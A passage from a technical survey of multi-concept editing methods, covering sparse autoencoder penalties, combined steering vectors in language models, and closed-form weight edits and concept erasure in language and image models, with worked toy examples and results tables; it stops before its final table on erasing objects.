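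In GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between different features being active by 7.5%, compared with an ordinary autoencoder. A language model also scored how closely text descriptions of the features fit their behaviour, with 0 as chance and 1 as perfect. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of the matched features improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. Training the two autoencoders together without the penalty had no consistent effect, so the benefit came from the penalty. At the highest penalty strength tested, however, features became active together more often than in the ordinary autoencoder.

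The method also split some features that covered several uses of a word. For example, it split a feature for "too" into one for "too hot" and another for "me too". But Levinson's description scores for the two new features were 0.68 and 0.17, both below the original's 0.73, so the split didn't make the feature easier to describe. In Gemma 2 9B, description scores rose by 8.6% at the same setting, but training had not finished and the correlation results were mixed.

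Levinson didn't test whether editing the new features causes less interference. Features that are less often active together could still affect the same later computation. A suitable next step would be to run MIB's masking test on both kinds of autoencoder at the same reconstruction error, because the penalty makes reconstruction worse, which alone can lower the score.

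## How are several steering directions trained together?

A subspace swap needs a second input to copy from, but a steering vector works on any prompt. The usual way to steer several traits is to train one vector for each and add them all. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat. They wanted a model that was warmer but less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Each vector was the average activation on examples with the trait minus the average on examples without it. They then measured how often the model preferred the answer that showed the trait when it had two to choose from:

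| Edit | Prefers the sycophantic answer, % | Prefers the warm answer, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both vectors added | 51.5 | 30.0 |

The combined edit reduced the model's warmth to 30.0%, about half its level without steering. On its own, the sycophancy vector lowered warmth by 35.0 points and the warmth vector raised it by 4.5. Adding both effects to the unsteered level gives 31.0%, close to the measured value, so the drop doesn't come from an interaction between the vectors. The sycophancy vector's training did not take its effect on warmth into account.

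Summing steering vectors can also fail when the vectors are not orthogonal or differ greatly in length. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) compared vectors for conversational tones at a middle layer of Llama-3.2-3B. "Concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so adding both partly cancels each. "Casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both applies their shared component twice. Among their vectors for personality traits, the longest at layer 7 was 2.8 times as long as the shortest and would dominate a plain sum.

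### A penalty on overlapping directions

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, train the vectors under one objective that penalises overlap. They work mainly with image classifiers and use concept activation vectors (CAVs), which point from the activations of images without a concept towards those of images with it. For a single concept, training fits each activation as

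activation ≈ t·w + b,

where t is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the others. The best w is half the difference between the two class averages, so this kind of CAV is closer to an edit vector than to a detector.

For several concepts, they scale the vectors to length 1, stack them as the rows of a matrix C and minimise

L = L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖².

The matrix CCᵀ holds the cosine of every pair, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 contribute 0.6² twice, once for each order, for a penalty of 0.72. Perpendicular vectors contribute nothing. The weight α sets how much overlap counts relative to fit.

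Erogullari and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with labels for 40 attributes. CAVs trained separately were similar for attributes that often occur together, such as smiling and high cheekbones. The researchers tried α at every power of ten from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ on VGG16, a standard image classifier. They checked that each vector still matched its concept using AUROC, the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random image without it.

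For penalty weights α between 10⁻⁴ and 1, the vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and the average AUROC was slightly higher than without the penalty. At larger weights, the average dropped sharply. The change in AUROC also differed between concepts. In a separate run that started from already trained CAVs, "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most.

A large penalty weight α fails because the penalty doesn't depend on the images. In two dimensions, the penalty is zero for (1, 0) and (0, 1), for (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), and for (−1, 0) and (0, 1), even though the first vector in the last pair points away from its own concept. When α is huge, training settles on the first perpendicular set it reaches, and from a random start that set has little relation to the concepts.

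Erogullari and colleagues suggest that the small rise in AUROC comes from optimising all the concepts jointly. The algebra suggests otherwise. For each concept, the fit term equals

L_CAV = constant + s‖w − w*‖²,

where w* is the vector that separate training finds, and s depends only on how many images have the concept and how many don't. The joint objective therefore uses the images only through the separately trained vectors and these counts. Minimising it amounts to training separately, then moving the vectors apart while keeping each one near its starting point. Vectors for rare concepts move the most, since s is about five times as large for a concept in half of the images as for one in 5% of them.

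You can make a similar correction without training. If the original vectors are linearly independent and form the rows of a matrix C, then (CCᵀ)^(−1/2) C gives the set of perpendicular unit vectors closest to them. The rise in AUROC probably comes from removing overlap, since a difference of averages was not the best possible detector.

Removing overlap did help with editing. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the blonde images in CelebA and 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blonde hair would learn to rely on it. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of the rest. Subtracting the separately trained timestamp direction helped slightly on test images with timestamps but clearly lowered accuracy on clean ones. Subtracting the direction trained with the penalty worked well on both. They got that direction by training the separately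 trained vectors further with the penalty, so the result supports correcting for overlap but doesn't show that the vectors have to be trained together from the start.

### Vectors with gates

Adding a vector to every token risks changing tokens that need no change. In Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, the remedy is MAT-Steer, which learns a gate for each attribute together with its vector. With a for a token's activation, the edit is

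new a = a + Σ G_t(a) θ_t, where G_t(a) = σ(w_t·a + b_t).

Here θ_t is the vector for attribute t, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open on "harmed" and stay nearly closed on "the". After the edit, MAT-Steer rescales the activation to its original length.

The training loss has four terms:

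- The alignment term compares the edited activations of undesirable examples with the unedited activations of desirable ones. It compares whole distributions, including their spread, so it doesn't need matched pairs of responses.
- A preservation term penalises an attribute's gate for opening on examples that are already desirable for that attribute.
- A sparsity term penalises the total gate values on undesirable examples, which pushes many of them towards zero.
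- The orthogonality term adds up the squared cosines between vectors. For two vectors with a cosine of 0.6 it is again 0.72.

Unlike the CAV objective, this one can't be split into training the vectors separately and adjusting them later. The alignment term applies every attribute's vector to each example, so the loss rises if the helpfulness vector pushes toxic examples away from the non-toxic ones. The term measures this only in the edited layer's activations, not in the text the model generates.

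Nguyen and colleagues tested MAT-Steer on Llama-3.1-8B with multiple-choice questions about truthfulness, toxicity and bias. It raised accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on Toxigen and from 51.8% to 60.3% on BBQ. The best competing method on each benchmark reached 58.6%, 55.9% and 58.1%. One competing method, which trained a small set of weight changes separately for each attribute and then merged them, reached 53.3%, 54.7% and 55.4%. But that method differs from MAT-Steer in both what it edits and how it trains.

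They also removed parts of MAT-Steer and measured accuracy on TruthfulQA:

| Version | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Full method | 61.9 |
| Without the preservation term | 57.4 |
| Without the sparsity term | 58.1 |
| Without the orthogonality term | 59.7 |
| Without rescaling | 59.9 |
| Alignment term only | 53.8 |
| Alignment and orthogonality terms only | 54.4 |

Orthogonality raised the score by about 2 points in the full method and by half a point when added to alignment alone. Both terms that control the gates raised it more. These scores measure only truthfulness, so they don't show whether orthogonality served its purpose of protecting the other two attributes.

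A separate test suggests that the gates work as intended. On 100 toxic sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the gates for other attributes averaged 0.14. On 100 neutral sentences, the averages were 0.08 and 0.12. An editor can avoid much interference by applying vectors only where they are needed.

### One classifier for every attribute

Oozeer and co-workers introduced K-Steering in 2025. As Ghasemi and colleagues describe it, K-Steering trains one small neural network to recognise every attribute from an activation. To steer, it uses the gradient of the network's attribute scores instead of fixed steering vectors. The gradient shows how a small change to the activation would change the scores, and K-Steering moves the activation accordingly.

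Because the network is nonlinear, the edit can vary with the input, unlike a fixed vector. The attributes are also trained together in that they share a classifier, but it is trained to recognise attributes, and its loss doesn't include the side effects of edits. With a linear classifier and the toy readouts (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the gradient of concept 1's score would be (1, 0), the same uncorrected edit that separate training gives. Adding an attribute also requires retraining the classifier.

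### Combining vectors after training

ORBIT, the method of Ghasemi and colleagues, needs no joint training. It starts with the difference of averages for each attribute and adds a second direction that captures most of the remaining variation between paired examples. These directions together span one shared subspace. For each token, ORBIT then does the following:

1. Take the dot product of the activation with each attribute's main direction. Only attributes with a negative result need correction.
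2. Add up the main directions of those attributes, weighting each by how negative its result is.
3. Rotate the part of the activation inside the shared subspace until it points along this sum, keeping its length.
4. Leave the rest of the activation as it was.

An optional last step pushes the activation further within the subspace. ORBIT builds a perpendicular basis for the subspace, but the target is still a weighted sum of the original directions, so the overlap between them remains. The rotation can also erase an attribute that was already present. In a toy layer with main directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (−1, 2) needs correction only for concept 1. ORBIT rotates it to (2.24, 0), which lowers concept 2 from 2 to 0.

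Ghasemi and colleagues tested five tones and five personality traits, including deception and empathy, in three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini rated each target attribute from 0 to 10. The table averages the scores over the three models:

| Targets | No steering | Added vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.9 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Two tones | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
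| Three tones | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| One trait | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| Two traits | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Three traits | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

ORBIT did better than added vectors in 16 of the 18 settings behind these averages. But on traits, more than half of its lead appeared even with a single target, when there is nothing to combine. Ghasemi and colleagues think this is because ORBIT can edit every layer, since a rotation keeps the activation's length. They applied the added vectors at only one layer. The scores also cover only the attributes the edit was meant to strengthen, so they don't measure changes in the others.

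Another test better isolates the combination step because every method in it used rotations. When the targets were empathy and sycophancy, ORBIT raised empathy from 6.75 to 8.75 and sycophancy from 1.94 to 3.44. Applying the rotations in sequence or adding their effects never raised sycophancy above 2.00. For "concise" and "expert", whose directions conflict, ORBIT averaged 7.03 and the best simple combination averaged 6.91. That difference is tiny, and all the attribute scores in both tests are consistent with being averages over only 16 responses.

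#### Setting levels instead of adding vectors

Ogasawara and colleagues make two changes to separately trained vectors. The first sets a trait to a chosen level instead of shifting it by a fixed amount, so an activation already at that level along the vector doesn't change.

If two vectors overlap, setting the second level partly undoes the change to the first. The paper's second modification prevents this by writing the part of the activation that the vectors span as a weighted sum, z₁u₁ + z₂u₂, and changing the weights. Changing z₁ doesn't affect z₂, so the order no longer matters.

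This method keeps the edit vectors and derives new readouts for them, the reverse of the dual basis, which derives edit vectors from readout directions. The new readouts are independent by construction, but the model doesn't necessarily use them. For example, with edit vectors u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the activation (0.6, 0.8) has readouts z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1. Setting z₁ to 1 changes the activation to (1.6, 0.8) and leaves z₂ at 1. But if the model reads concept 2 along (0.6, 0.8), the value it reads rises from 1 to 1.6.

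In the experiment with warmth and sycophancy, this method raised warmth from 30.0% to 43.0%, while sycophancy stayed at 51.5%. A version that adds fixed amounts to z₁ and z₂ raised warmth to 42.0%. This 12-point gain is puzzling because adding an amount to z₁ moves the activation by that amount along u₁, just as ordinary steering does. The two should give identical results at equal strengths, so the gain presumably comes from a difference in strength or implementation.

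Ogasawara and colleagues also tested pairs of correlated traits, such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. They measured how much the second trait's setting disturbed the first, and how far they could move the first while holding the second low or high. The averages for Llama 2, in differences between the two answers' logits (the model's raw scores), were:

| Method | Disturbance | Range, second trait low | Range, second trait high |
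|---|---|---|---|
| Adding vectors | 1.51 | 1.55 | 1.79 |
| Setting levels in turn | 0.98 if set first, 0.36 if set second | 3.22 | 3.04 |
| Setting z₁ and z₂ | 0.83 | 3.22 | 3.51 |

Most of the improvement in range came from setting levels rather than from separating the vectors. When a language model rated open-ended answers instead, setting levels one after another had almost no effect, and setting z₁ and z₂ did slightly better than adding vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the range was larger than with added vectors when the second trait was low (0.69 compared with 0.54) but smaller when it was high (0.38 compared with 0.62).

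### Does joint training beat later correction?

The direct comparisons favour later correction, but they are weak evidence. Ghasemi and colleagues tested MAT-Steer on pairs of traits in Llama-3.1-8B, where it scored 1.51, compared with 1.42 for no steering and 3.08 for ORBIT. The text was as coherent as without steering. MAT-Steer therefore hardly steered the model in this test, so the result doesn't show whether its vectors interfere less when they do have an effect. K-Steering has the same problem in some settings, particularly in Qwen-2.5-7B, where it barely changed the traits or the coherence.

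A second test aimed for responses that were more helpful, more coherent and shorter. On scales from 0 to 4, the averages were:

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

MAT-Steer moved all three scores the wrong way, but the gap between it and ORBIT could come from the training data as easily as from the method. MAT-Steer learned from responses that people had rated, while ORBIT used pairs of prompts with opposite instructions. In the rated data, helpful responses may tend to be long, which would make these goals harder to separate.

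Ogasawara and colleagues couldn't reproduce MAT-Steer's setup, so they compared their results with its published ones. Setting z₁, z₂ and z₃ for three traits gained 15.5 points on TruthfulQA, 6.0 on Toxigen and 10.0 on BBQ, while MAT-Steer gained 12.0, 9.5 and 8.5. However, the two studies used different versions of Llama-3.1-8B and different forms of the questions. On Toxigen, the unsteered model scored 89.0% in one study and 48.1% in the other, so the first had much less room for improvement. Setting z₁, z₂ and z₃ without separating the vectors did better still on all three tests.

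None of this shows an advantage for joint training. For CAVs, joint training is algebraically a form of later correction. It could help MAT-Steer, whose vectors and gates adapt to one another, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report a version that trains each attribute's vector and gate in their own run. Adding that version, with and without a correction for overlap, would be a small extension of their ablations.

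### Why perpendicular edits can still interfere

An orthogonality penalty compares edit vectors with each other, but interference depends on how edit vectors line up with readouts. The toy layer with readouts (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) makes the difference visible. The table gives the penalty after scaling the vectors to length 1:

| Edit vectors for concepts 1 and 2 | Penalty | First edit changes concepts 1 and 2 by | Second edit changes concepts 1 and 2 by |
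|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.72 | 1 and 0.6 | 0.6 and 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 and 0.6 | 0 and 0.8 |
| (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95) | 0 | 0.95 and 0.32 | 0.32 and 0.95 |
| (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) | 0.72 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but the first still raises concept 2 by 0.6. The third pair, the perpendicular pair closest to the readouts, only halves the side effect. The last pair has no side effects, but its penalty is as high as that of the uncorrected vectors. When two readouts have a cosine of 0.6, the edits without side effects have a cosine of −0.6, so the penalty pushes training away from those edits.

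A better objective would penalise ‖VᵀU − I‖², where the columns of V are the edit vectors and those of U are the readouts. This penalty is zero only when each edit raises its own concept by 1 and is perpendicular to the other readouts. Computing it requires knowing the readouts or measuring each edit's effects directly, which may be why methods use the simpler penalty.

The simpler penalty can still be the right choice when the overlap comes from the training examples rather than the model. Suppose a model reads two concepts along (1, 0) and (0, 1), each concept is present in half of the examples, and their labels have a correlation of 0.6. The differences of averages then point along (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), because examples of one concept usually contain the other. The closest perpendicular pair is (1, 0) and (0, 1), the directions the model reads. Neckties and moustaches in CelebA may be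 an example, which would explain why the penalty helped there.

#### The causal inner product

Park and co-workers (2024) question whether the ordinary dot product is the right way to measure angles between concepts. At a model's last layer, token scores are dot products between the activation and a vector for each token. If you stretched the activation space and changed the token vectors to compensate, every score would stay the same. The dot product of an edit vector with a readout would also stay the same, but the angle between two edit vectors could change. So that angle alone can't determine whether the edits interfere.

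Their causal inner product replaces the dot product u₁·u₂ with u₁ᵀMu₂. The matrix M makes the readouts of two concepts perpendicular whenever the concepts can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. Multiplying a readout by M then gives its edit vector. For the toy readouts, one suitable M has the rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125). The readouts are perpendicular under this product, since (1, 0)M(0.6, 0.8)ᵀ = 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. Multiplying them by M gives the edit vectors (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), the clean pair in the table.

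Park and co-workers estimate M as the inverse of the covariance matrix of the model's token vectors, so an editor can calculate a concept's edit vector without listing the other concepts. The estimate relies on assumptions about how concepts vary across the vocabulary, and it applies only at the last layer.

#### Effects in later layers

Wollschläger and co-workers found in 2025 that directions that are orthogonal at one layer can still affect each other through later layers. Ogasawara and colleagues also found that warmth and sycophancy remained linked after they had separated the two coordinates. When they lowered sycophancy and raised warmth together, warmth was still 18.5 points below its level without steering. They attribute this to overlap in the model's representations that the two vectors don't capture.

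## How are many edits written into the weights at once?

Unlike a steering vector, which an editor can switch off before the next prompt, a weight edit stays in place, so later edits act on a matrix that earlier ones have already changed. Someone who wants to change hundreds of facts or concepts can compute the changes one after another or solve for them together, and the resulting models can differ a great deal.

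### Keys and values

Many weight-editing methods treat a matrix W as a memory. The input vector k is a key, and the output vector Wk is its value. In the second matrix of a feed-forward block, the key is the vector of neuron activations, so facts that activate many of the same neurons tend to have overlapping keys.

A small example is a matrix with two inputs and one output, which is a pair of weights, both starting at zero. We want the key (1, 0) to give the value 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8) to give 0. Both keys have length 1, so the smallest edit that corrects a key's value adds the key, multiplied by the error, to the weights.

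| Step | Weights | Value of (1, 0) | Value of (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Correct the first key | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Correct the second key | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Correct the first key again | (1, −0.48) | 1 | 0.22 |
| Correct the second key again | (0.87, −0.65) | 0.87 | 0 |
| Solve for both keys together | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

The second edit undoes 36% of the first. The joint solution meets both targets. It equals the clean edit v1 from the earlier example because it satisfies the same two equations.

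Repeating the two edits also works, but slowly. Each round multiplies the remaining error by 0.36, the square of the cosine between the keys, so the error falls below 0.01 after five rounds. If the cosine were 0.95, reaching that error would take 45 rounds.

An editor who remembers the first key can avoid repeating edits by restricting the second edit to directions perpendicular to that key, which here leaves only (0, 1). Moving from (1, 0) along that direction until the second key gives 0 leads directly to (1, −0.75). The damage from sequential editing therefore comes from ignoring earlier keys, which an editor can avoid by revisiting or protecting them.

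### One formula for all the edits

When there are more keys than inputs, usually no matrix meets every target. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) then settles for the smallest total error, using the sum given earlier over a list of concepts to edit, E, and a list to preserve, P. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, find the minimum by setting the derivative of that sum to zero:

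Σ_E (Wc − v\*)cᵀ + Σ_P (Wc − W₀c)cᵀ = 0.

As before, c is a concept's vector and W₀ is the original matrix, while v\* is the new value. To erase an artist's style, for instance, v\* can be the value that W₀ gives for "art". Collecting the terms with W gives

W = (Σ_E v\*cᵀ + Σ_P W₀ccᵀ)(Σ_E ccᵀ + Σ_P ccᵀ)⁻¹.

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors span the whole input space. UCE ensures this by adding every coordinate axis to the preservation list.

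TIME, an earlier method by Orgad and co-workers, has no list of concepts to preserve. It adds λ‖W − W₀‖² to the errors on the edited concepts, which penalises any change to the weights. Gandikota and colleagues show that TIME is UCE with only the coordinate axes on the preservation list, each with weight λ. If e is a vector of length 1 along an axis, the sum of eeᵀ over all the axes is the identity matrix I, so the formula becomes

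W = (Σ_E v\*cᵀ + λW₀)(Σ_E ccᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

TIME therefore protects every direction equally, whether or not the model uses it. In the toy example with λ = 0.1, using TIME to give (1, 0) the value 1 produces the weights (0.91, 0), which change the value of (0.6, 0.8) by 0.55. Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the preservation list makes the weights (0.87, −0.56) and reduces that change to 0.07.

The formula also allows edits to be added later, because it depends on earlier edits only through the totals in its two brackets. An editor who stores those totals, adds the terms for each new concept and solves again gets exactly the joint solution, whatever the order of the edits. The stored matrices don't grow with the number of edits. The result is no longer exact when the method edits several layers, because changing an early layer alters the keys that reach later ones.

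Gandikota and colleagues tested whether a preservation list helps when correcting gender imbalance in Stable Diffusion's images of 35 professions. They measured the difference between each gender's share and one half, divided by one half. The average deviation was 0.67 in the original model, 0.44 with TIME, 0.31 with TIME plus a preservation list, and 0.22 with UCE. UCE's further improvement came with a different procedure, which repeatedly generates images, adjusts the target values and solves again, moving each profession to the preservation list once it is close enough to balance.

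Preservation can still fail for individual concepts. "Counselor" started with a deviation of 0.06, close enough to balance to be put on the preservation list from the start, but ended at 0.40.

They also combined the profession corrections with edits that erased 100 artistic styles and suppressed nudity. The average deviation for professions was 0.27, slightly worse than with the profession edits alone. Detected nudity fell by 58%, compared with 49% when nudity was the only target.

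### Editing facts in language models

MEMIT, which Meng and co-workers published in 2023, applies the same algebra to facts in language models. It first finds a value for each fact separately, one that makes the model give the new answer. It then solves for the weight change that stores all these values together:

ΔW = RKᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K are the keys of the edited facts, and the columns of R are the desired changes in their values. C is a sum of kkᵀ over keys from a large sample of ordinary text. Gandikota and colleagues derive this formula from UCE's by assuming that the preservation list covers most of what the model knows. The editor doesn't have to list the facts to protect, because C gives more protection to directions that are more common in the keys of ordinary text. MEMIT optimises each fact's value separately, then solves for the weight change for all the facts together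 and spreads it over several layers.

For a single edit with key k, the formula also gives the side effect on any other key q. As a fraction of the edit's effect on its own key, the side effect is

p = kᵀC⁻¹q ÷ kᵀC⁻¹k.

With the toy keys and C equal to the identity matrix, p is 0.6. The edit leaves q unchanged only if p is zero, meaning the two keys are perpendicular after adjusting for C.

In *Knowledge in Superposition*, Hu and co-workers (2024) traced the failure of lifelong editing, in which edits keep arriving, to this kind of overlap. They extended the formula to a sequence of edits and found an interference term that vanishes when the keys of different facts don't overlap in this sense. The overlaps they measured in many language models were centred on zero, but with more extreme values than a bell curve. They call any such overlap superposition, which is a looser use of the word than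 in the first section, since two keys can overlap even in a layer with enough dimensions for every feature.

A long series of edits can damage other facts even when the average overlap is zero. Suppose the side effects on one fact are independent and typically 1% as large as an edit. Their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after 10,000 edits it is typically as large as one edit. Extreme overlaps also damage a few facts much more than the rest.

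AlphaEdit, which Fang and co-workers introduced in 2024, restricts the weight change to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. It calculates these directions from C and projects the change onto them, so the keys of preserved facts give almost the same values as before. This projection onto the null space of the preserved keys follows the same idea as Zhang and colleagues' double-projection method for image generators. AlphaEdit's objective also includes the keys of earlier edits, which the naive sequence in the toy example lacks. As with the double-projection method, preserving too much can leave too few directions for an edit.

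Solving for more edits together isn't always better. In a 2024 study of Llama-3 with up to 4,096 edits, Yoon and co-workers found that large batches could damage the model more than the same number of edits made in smaller, consecutive batches. The joint solution has the smallest total error for the targets and weights in its objective, but those targets may be incompatible because MEMIT chooses each one separately.

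### Erasing many concepts from an image generator

Image generators provide more evidence about large numbers of edits because erasing artists, celebrities or objects from them is a common task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides the methods into fine-tuning, formulas that change the weights in one step, and interventions while the model runs. UCE belongs to the second group and edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer, where information from the prompt enters the image.

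Gandikota and colleagues erased some of 1,000 artists and put the rest on the preservation list, then generated images from ordinary captions. The CLIP score measures how well images match their captions, and FID (lower is better) measures how much a set of images differs statistically from real photographs.

| Artists erased | Artists preserved | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 31.32 | 14.49 |
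| 10 | 990 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 50 | 950 | 31.22 | 15.10 |
| 100 | 900 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Quality holds until about 100 erasures, then collapses. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. But each erased artist also leaves the preservation list, so protection shrinks as the number of erasures grows. The text vectors in this family of models have only 768 coordinates, so 500 erasures can affect much of the input space. A test with a fixed preservation list would help separate the effect of more erasures from the effect of less protection.

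The size of the preservation list matters. In another test, Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists and checked 100 others who were on neither the erasure list nor the preservation list. The damage to those 100 nearly disappeared once the preservation list had at least 500 names. A long list can therefore protect concepts that aren't on it, presumably because they resemble some that are.

These artist scores measure only preservation. Gandikota and colleagues measured both erasure and preservation for ten kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls. After UCE erased all ten together, a classifier recognised the right object in only 4.0% of images, and the CLIP score on ordinary captions was still 31.02.

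#### Changing the text encoder instead

EMCID edits the text encoder, which turns a prompt into vectors, rather than cross-attention. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a two-stage method, much like MEMIT. The first stage looks for a new value for each concept separately. To make "US president" produce Joe Biden, for example, it looks for a value that makes both the encoded prompt and the image generator's predictions match those for "Joe Biden".

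In its second stage, EMCID solves one weighted least-squares problem for all the concepts. The weight α sets how much the edits count relative to keys from a large set of image captions. The default, 0.5, gives the sum over edits and the sum over caption keys equal weight. EMCID applies the solution to several feed-forward blocks, from early layers to late ones.

Xiong and colleagues report successful edits of up to 1,000 concepts, and they put the limit of earlier methods at about 100. If the gain is real, it could come from at least three changes, none of which is joint training of the concepts' values. The method edits a different part of the model, optimises the values against the images, and uses more layers to hold the edits.

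#### Together or one after another

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) compared removing concepts all at once with removing them one after another. They removed between one and ten artistic styles from four recent image generators. Their methods included UCE and LocoEdit, which also uses a formula but changes only the layers that matter most for a concept. Their score gave equal weight to removing the targets and preserving everything else. For both UCE and LocoEdit, the score dropped sharply as sequential edits accumulated, and removing the styles together worked better. The pattern was the same for objects.

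This agrees with the toy example, but it tests the weakest form of sequential editing. Kumar and colleagues describe repeated edits to the weights and don't mention storing the earlier ones. With UCE, an editor could keep the two totals, or add an erased concept to the preservation list so that later edits preserve its new value.

The paper's own method, BLOCK, gives the same result in either order. It replaces a narrow layer between the text encoder and the image generator with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer using a few active features at a time. To remove a concept, BLOCK redirects the features activated by the concept's words so that those features produce the output for an empty prompt. Removing ten concepts one by one redirects the same features as removing them together.

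Erasing a concept can still interfere with one that should stay if the two share features. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK kept the target object out of 68.0% of images, while other objects remained recognisable in 93.0%. UCE kept the target out of more images, 84.5%, but other objects remained recognisable in only 82.2%.

Fine-tuning seems to have a similar problem with order. Gandikota and colleagues found that two fine-tuning methods damaged the model more when they erased artists one after another than all at once. But sequential erasure used 1,000 training steps per artist, while joint erasure used 1,000 in total, so part of the extra damage could come from the extra training.

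### One hundred celebrities

Recent methods do much better than UCE at erasing 100 celebrities. MACE (Lu et al., 2024) trains a separate adapter, a small low-rank change to the weights, for each concept, then merges the adapters by solving one least-squares problem. SPEED (2025) restricts its edit to the null space of preserved concepts, as AlphaEdit does for facts. RECE repeats a UCE-style edit to catch prompts that still bring the concept back.

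Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own, OCE, in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*. Each cell gives the percentage of images in which a detector recognised the erased celebrities (lower is better), followed by the percentage for 100 celebrities the model should still be able to generate (higher is better).

| Method | 10 erased | 50 erased | 100 erased |
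|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94.4 / 97.5 | 97.1 / 97.5 | 99.2 / 97.5 |
| UCE | 2.5 / 90.9 | 38.9 / 88.3 | 58.7 / 76.8 |
| RECE | 0.3 / 80.0 | 0.0 / 36.2 | 0.0 / 21.8 |
| MACE | 1.9 / 96.7 | 3.8 / 93.2 | 8.0 / 91.6 |
| SPEED | 3.2 / 96.5 | 4.0 / 95.1 | 5.2 / 92.7 |
| OCE | 0.6 / 96.9 | 2.7 / 95.9 | 3.4 / 94.4 |

RECE erased all 100 celebrities perfectly, but it also erased most of the ones it was meant to keep, which is why the two scores need to be read together. UCE got worse on both scores as the number of erasures grew, and at 100, more than half of its images still showed the person it was meant to remove. Solving for all the edits in one formula is evidently not enough. MACE does much better by merging separately trained adapters, but it took 30 minutes to erase 100 celebrities, while UCE, SPEED and OCE each took five seconds or less.

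OCE differs from the others in how it changes the matrix. Instead of adding something to W, it multiplies W by a rotation P (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which may also reflect). All the values turn together, so their lengths and the angles between them stay the same. In its simplest form, OCE chooses the P that minimises

‖PWC₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖PWC₀ − WC₀‖².

The columns of C₁ are the concepts to erase, those of C\* are their substitutes, and those of C₀ are the concepts to preserve. This is a standard problem with an exact solution.

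Sun and colleagues motivate the rotation with a small demonstration on the concept "cat". Halving the weights barely changed the images, a small rotation of the whole matrix changed what they showed, and separate rotations of each column ruined them. They conclude that an edit should preserve the angles. But this limits what an edit can do. If the rotation P leaves a preserved concept's value unchanged, the erased concept's new value must have the same dot product with it as the old one. A rotation therefore can't remove the overlap between an erased celebrity and a similar one whose value stays fixed.

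For many concepts, OCE relaxes the first term. It no longer sends each erased concept to its own substitute, and instead steers the erased concepts as a group towards the subspace that the substitutes span. Preserved concepts still have individual targets. Sun and colleagues tested this choice with 100 celebrities:

| Version of OCE | Erased celebrities recognised, % | Other celebrities recognised, % |
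|---|---|---|
| Individual targets for both | 7.6 | 91.4 |
| Subspaces for both | 4.5 | 93.0 |
| Subspace for erasure, individual targets for preservation | 3.4 | 94.4 |

With individual targets for both, the rotation does about as well as MACE and worse than SPEED, which adds to the weights in the ordinary way. OCE's advantage thus seems to come from giving up individual erasure targets rather than from rotating. This makes sense because 100 separate targets can conflict with one another and with the preserved concepts, and an editor rarely cares exactly what replaces each erased face. Sun and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the result may land between substitutes, so the method suits erasure better than precise replacement.

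### Different results for objects

The ranking changes completely when the targets are objects. *Forget Many, Forget Right* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested its method, ScaPre, and several other methods on erasing ten and then fifty kinds of object. The first number in each cell is the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased object. The second is the CLIP score on ordinary captions.

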